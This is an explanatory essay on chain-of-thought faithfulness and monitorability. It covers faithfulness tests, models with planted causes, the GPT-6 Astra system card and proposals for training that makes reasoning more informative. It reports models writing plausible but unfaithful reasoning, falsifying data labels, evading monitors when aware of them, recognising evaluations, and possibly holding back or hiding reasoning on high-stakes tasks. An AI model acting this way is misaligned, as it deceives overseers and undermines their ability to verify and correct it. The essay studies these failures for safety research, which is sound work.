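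The researchers conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target because its benefits spread more consistently. But the last row of the table leaves out one trained model, a Llama model on LogiQA, because it did exceptionally badly on the contextual tests. With that model included, the figure is 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for gains in the other direction. Unlearning still has a modest advantage in improving the four editing scores, with gains in 36 of 48 cases. However, it takes about 20 minutes per example on a powerful processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the reasoning short.

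The gains were also small. Before training, unlearning a step changed the answer for about 19% of steps on OpenBookQA. Training directly on this test added 4.8 percentage points on average, while training on the dots test added 4.0 and training on planted mistakes added only 1.0. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on average on the same questions and hardly changed on LogiQA.

Combining models trained on different tests raised some scores much further. Adding together the weight changes from two Llama models, one trained on cutting the reasoning short and the other on dots, produced a model that scored 0.38 on the first test, compared with 0.12 before any training. But its paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of zero, so the conflict remained.

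Reasoning can also become less plausible while scoring higher on several tests. When asked which kind of brake pads would stop a car quickest, the model wrongly chose wet ones both before and after training. Its original reasoning was that dry pads give the most friction, which doesn't support the answer. After training, it said that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent, which anyone who has cycled in the rain would reject. The answer now followed from the reasoning, and the score on the test that cuts the reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

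In other chains, the score for planted mistakes rose after the model removed redundant explanations. The model may then have had less text to help it recover from a mistake, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the original account was false.

FaithMATE states that no gold standard for faithfulness exists and that it measures how far the tests agree, not whether they are valid. It therefore can't settle which test is right. If tests share a flaw, scores on all of them could improve without the chains of thought becoming more faithful.

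### Models with a known cause

Researchers can check faithfulness tests themselves by building a model whose reasons they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, changed what models treated as facts so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. An ordinary model answers two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A version that treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers two. An explanation that counts the grape and the kiwifruit is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score that explanation higher for the first model, which a random test would do half the time.

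All seven measures in the study often failed to beat chance. They included the four editing tests and CC-SHAP, so most of FaithMATE's targets performed poorly in cases where the true reason is known. Scores on a continuous scale, which FaithMATE also uses, did better than yes-or-no verdicts. However, in the main experiments, the altered facts were in the prompt rather than the model's weights, and the researchers constructed the explanations instead of using the models' own, so a test that failed there could still work on natural reasoning.

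*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models whose whole chains of thought have known faults. The researchers finetuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model so that one reasoned in an encoded form, one wrote uninformative filler, and one wrote a full derivation although the prompt had already revealed the answer. They kept versions without these faults for comparison. The third model was meant to copy the revealed answer, but it could also work through the problem and reach the same result, so researchers can be unsure what produced an answer even when they planted the fault themselves.

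*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether models could report numerical causes of their choices. Finetuning taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the features of the options they chose between, as a tenant might weigh a flat's rent against its size. The weights the models used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, and training on accurate reports made their reports more accurate. Reports from the models before finetuning had almost no correlation with the new weights, so general knowledge wasn't enough to guess them. But the weights summarise many decisions, so a correct report of them doesn't show how the model made any single one.

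Human labels are another possible standard, but they also have problems. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares measures of faithfulness with human labels for 1,304 chains from a public benchmark, and finds that detection fails where the models' answers are wrong. The benchmark's documentation and data disagreed about what some of the labels meant. More fundamentally, the labelers couldn't see the models' computation either.

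Developers could use models whose behaviour has a known cause to test a training method as well as a measure. Suppose they finetune a delivery planner to favour one supplier, then apply the method without any examples about suppliers. They could count how often the reasoning mentions the preference when it changed the plan. They would also need to apply the method to a twin model without the preference. If the twin's reasoning mentions favouring the supplier just as often, the method has taught the models to report a preference whether or not they have one.

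A model that reports planted causes might still fail to report others. A preference planted by a short round of finetuning may be easier to report than one that developed gradually over a long training run, and developers can't plant a cause that they haven't thought of. Jia and colleagues, whose method made shortcuts more visible, similarly warn that models trained with it may learn kinds of obfuscation that the evaluations don't cover.

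### What a convincing evaluation would contain

A convincing evaluation would use tests that were chosen before training and kept out of the reward. It should include both families of faithfulness test, and influences of a different kind from those in the training examples. Hase and Potts's method did well on new cues that favoured an option but failed on cues that argued against one, and a narrower evaluation would have missed that failure. The evaluation should report each detection rate with the number of cases behind it, so that readers can distinguish clearer reasoning from changed behaviour.

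The evaluation should also test both properties on the same chains. If 80% of a model's chains are plausible and 80% are faithful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. When researchers know a cause of the model's answers, they can measure how many chains are both plausible and faithful about that cause. They check whether each chain reports the cause and have readers judge whether the same chain is plausible.

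The readers in these tests should be people. FaithMATE leaves out a user study on the grounds that people can't judge faithfulness, but only people can show whether a chain is plausible to them. Readers could judge whether each answer in a mix of right and wrong ones is correct, then predict the model's answer to a changed question, with and without seeing the reasoning. If training makes them accept more wrong answers but doesn't improve their predictions, it has made the reasoning more persuasive but no more useful.

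The same report should include task performance from several training runs. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment on shortened reasoning, accuracy on science questions was 46.6% with their method's penalty and 27.4% without it. The chains produced without the penalty were also nearly four times as long and harder to monitor. Results can also vary widely between runs, as they did for the two repaired customer-support models.

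The least explored question is whether the gains survive further training. Anwar and colleagues leave it to future work. The gains may not last, because in Turpin and colleagues' experiments a model that had learned to ignore cues soon followed them again once doing so earned a reward. To find out, researchers could apply a method, resume ordinary outcome-based training, and repeat every test at intervals. A second run could add mild pressure on the reasoning, like the pressure developers have applied by accident. If the gains fade in either run, developers would have to apply the method as the last stage before release, and again after every update.

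## Does this need alignment work of its own?

If developers have to reapply a method after every update, it matters whether they could get the same result without it. The case for dedicated work is that neither making models more capable nor training them to be helpful and honest in general will make their reasoning both plausible and faithful, so that goal needs its own training objective, data and tests.

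The second half could be wrong even if the first is right, because specialised training might not work either, or might not be worth doing. Developers could instead protect the reasoning they already get, or stop relying on it.

### Greater capability

A more capable model can write clearer explanations, but it also needs to write down fewer of its steps. OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle linked gains in no-CoT capability to pre-training and architecture, and linked gains in control over the reasoning to reinforcement learning and model-written text.

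A model may be able to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, or to disguise the reasoning it writes, yet do neither. OpenAI therefore treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The effect of pre-training is the hardest to avoid, because few developers would choose a worse base model to keep its reasoning visible. OpenAI measured the quality of pre-training by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pre-training is designed to lower perplexity. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with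 lower perplexity after pre-training can later do more without written reasoning. This correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since developers improve many things at once.

Architecture matters because a long calculation has to pass through the text only if the model can't finish it internally. If a problem takes 1,000 dependent steps and a model can do 100 of them before each token, it must write down an intermediate result at least nine times. If it can do 200, it may need to do so only four times. A looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer gains steps by running the same layers several times before each token. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 about designs that go further and reason in the network's internal activity, because such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

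When the UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, it tracks the properties that monitorability depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning was much less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the test suite that Guan and colleagues built. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions generally did worse too. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of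 that gain to flaws in the tests.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence that a monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two. One of those two combined health questions with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them. The argument about snow and latitude has the same fault, and Astra is one of the most capable models available.

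Astra can also do far more without writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete without a chain of thought, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. The table compares the two models on other measures from the system card:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
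| Runs with falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of being tested, in the coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about how to reason | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first two rows show better behaviour, and the last two show why that behaviour is harder to verify. The instructions in the last row were harmless, such as using only lowercase letters, but a model that can follow them may also be able to keep other things out of its reasoning.

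When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so OpenAI thinks the danger is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

### Disputed causes

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase. Control rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and the rise correlated with growth in the model's capability without a chain of thought.

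*Astra is hard to monitor* points out that this account leaves out changes in the pre-training data, which may now include many descriptions of how developers monitor reasoning. The experiment with invented documents about a monitor makes this suspicion reasonable. Even if the reasoning wasn't graded directly, training could still have shaped it indirectly, for example through rewards for the final output.

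The public argument was mostly about Astra's architecture, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Fortune (2026), several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about OpenAI making the technique normal and other companies extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

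*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions the link between looping and hidden reasoning. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), the argument is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. The site also reports a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example above, doubling the depth reduced the written results from nine to four, which is a real loss but leaves nearly half of them in the text.

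Raschka's explanation fits the shorter chains, but not the tests where Astra was harder to monitor even at equal length. OpenAI's denial covers only control over the reasoning, but its study of the model lifecycle found that some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought. Looping may therefore have contributed to what Astra can do without one.

More careful training could restore Astra's monitorability if indirect pressure or training data reduced it, but won't be enough if the cause was general capability.

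### Leaving the reasoning alone

Outcome-based training gives a model no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, and there is strong evidence that penalising what the reasoning reveals can create that incentive. Leaving the reasoning alone also takes little work and gives the model no reasoning score to exploit. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from such training pressure in the long term.

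Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when training and releasing models. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they think a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if grading the reasoning made the model much better aligned. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out useful safety methods.

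Astra is the best evidence that keeping training pressure off the reasoning isn't enough. OpenAI tried to do this, apparently without any significant lapse into grading the reasoning directly, and monitorability still fell. Pachocki adds that the rule against such pressure is becoming harder to apply, because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text is less clear.

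The rule may also forbid too much. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* argues that the effect of rewarding the reasoning depends on how that reward combines with the reward for the output. If the text that earns the reasoning reward also helps the model produce a correct output, training can strengthen transparent reasoning. This theory predicted how monitorability changed in two simple settings, one with backdoors in code and one with a series of coin flips. Avoiding penalties on what the reasoning reveals therefore remains a sensible default, but the case for avoiding every reward that involves the reasoning is weaker.

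### A dedicated stage of training

Developers train models to behave well rather than waiting for good behaviour to emerge from capability, and Anwar and colleagues think they should treat monitorability the same way. They propose a dedicated training stage to supplement the policy of not applying optimisation pressure to the reasoning. Their reward for informative reasoning doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to learn to evade.

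Anwar and colleagues say such training should improve even the least informative chains, preserve the model's useful abilities, and not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning. Their training objective directly addresses the first two requirements, but they concede that no training objective can guarantee the third.

This stage might help with most of the decline seen in Astra, which came from chains that lacked information, the fault that the reward targets. The reward had already restored part of what shortening removed from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. But it would probably not help with the patient's opinion, for the same reason that it does little to expose other cues. Counterfactual Simulation Training is better suited to that fault, so developers may need several kinds of specialised training.

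Korbak and colleagues say that models write out their reasoning either because they can't do the task otherwise or because they tend to think out loud. A deeper objection is therefore that extra training can strengthen the tendency, but a model that doesn't need the text may still leave things out when it has a reason to. Hiding the question while the model answers means it needs the text to answer, but the text still doesn't need to include what prompted the reasoning.

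OpenAI is looking for training that encourages monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. Its other lines of work include monitoring the network's internal activity and reversing the increase in control, and it acknowledges real uncertainty about whether any of this work will succeed. The published evidence for a dedicated stage comes from much less capable models, some of which researchers had deliberately damaged. This evidence justifies trying the method on a leading model but doesn't show that it would work there.

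### Relying on other evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation without further verification. One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

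In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for sums of similar numbers. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is weaker evidence about chains of thought. But it shows that a model can give a false account of how it reached an answer without any apparent motive to deceive.

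Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but test their faithfulness and report the results next to any claim that depends on it. They also distinguish failures by how useful the text remains. A rationalisation like the trigonometry derivation is actively misleading, whereas reasoning that omits a shortcut may be incomplete but not false.

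Other kinds of evidence have gaps too. Actions often reveal more than reasoning does. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw Astra's actions did much better than those that read only its chain of thought. But if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Its internal activity might, though Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that turning research on internal activity into reliable tools would take further breakthroughs. Pachocki hopes to combine the approaches by training monitors with direct access to the network's internals.

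The case for using other evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on reasoning text alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly recommends monitoring reasoning text as one layer of defence among several. But the need for other evidence is a weak argument against specialised work, because verifying the text requires faithfulness tests, which general training doesn't supply.

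### General training in honesty

A thoroughly honest model might report the influences on its answers without any special training, and it would be less likely to have anything dangerous to hide. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring as an extra layer. General training may also help as a side effect, since Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor early in training, depending on the data.

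Astra provides an indirect test of this hope. It falsified data far less often than its predecessor and received fewer flags for deception, but its reasoning became less informative. On health questions, its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, while its reasoning made that opinion's influence harder to detect. This is only one test, and it doesn't isolate the effect of honesty training, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if general honesty were enough.

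The difference may arise partly because honesty training usually judges what a model tells users, and developers who avoid training on the reasoning deliberately exclude it from that judgment. Any benefit to the reasoning must then come from generalisation, which can also teach a model to make its reasoning as presentable as its answers. Honesty is also limited by what a model is able to report. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did addition may have been a sincere mistake, to the extent that a model can be sincere.

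General alignment may also be lost in later training. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts start out well aligned can learn to distort them if training pushes it hard enough towards a difficult goal. The resulting text would still sound principled, so it would be plausible without being faithful.

Developers also need evidence that their honesty training worked. Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment methods is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. Apollo Research, which ran the test with falsified labels, found that Astra often recognised that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Informative reasoning could help show whether good behaviour in a test is genuine, which gives developers who rely on honesty training more reason to want it.

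### Costs and who bears them

The developer would pay for the extra training. Anwar and colleagues compute their reward from responses that reinforcement learning already samples, but the program has to score each output after every chain for the same question, which means 64 scores for eight responses. The developer would also have to repeat its tests of faithfulness and ability after each update.

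Users would share the running costs. Repairing gpt-oss-120b's shortened reasoning, for example, made its median chain on science questions 47% longer, and longer chains take more time and computing power, which customers may pay for by the token. But the extra text may also make monitoring more useful, if it is informative. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at what it calls significant compute cost.

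Much of the benefit goes to people who bear none of the burden. A developer that gives up shorter chains or a more efficient architecture may lose customers to one that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. According to Fortune, he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

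A standard would require developers to publish comparable measurements. Davies and Bearman propose four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the monitor benefits from reading the reasoning. Their audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

If developers avoid the expense, others may bear it later. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), a legal commentary, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, for instance, the company might have little evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

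Developers may still benefit from this work. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring decline further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. If it keeps that promise, a method that restores monitorability could let it release models it would otherwise have to hold back.

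### Could a model learn to manage its reasoning?

Training for informative reasoning could also teach a model what its overseers like to read. It might then reason informatively on routine tasks but withhold information when more was at stake. Average monitorability would rise, and people would trust the reasoning more even on high-stakes tasks, where it would be least trustworthy.

The dedicated stage didn't meaningfully increase gpt-oss-120b's control over its reasoning, but that model had little control to begin with. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models generally struggled to control their reasoning. Astra is much better at it, and in some tests it tried to evade monitoring just because it knew a monitor was present. Training that is harmless in a model with little control could have a different effect in one like Astra.

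Avoiding a dedicated stage wouldn't remove this risk, because Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning not meant to affect it. For a fair test, researchers would take two copies of the same model, give only one the dedicated stage, and then continue ordinary training on both. They would compare the copies' control over chains of equal length, since long chains are harder to control. They would also need tasks where the model can gain from concealment, because a model that conceals its reasoning only when it benefits could do well on all other tasks.
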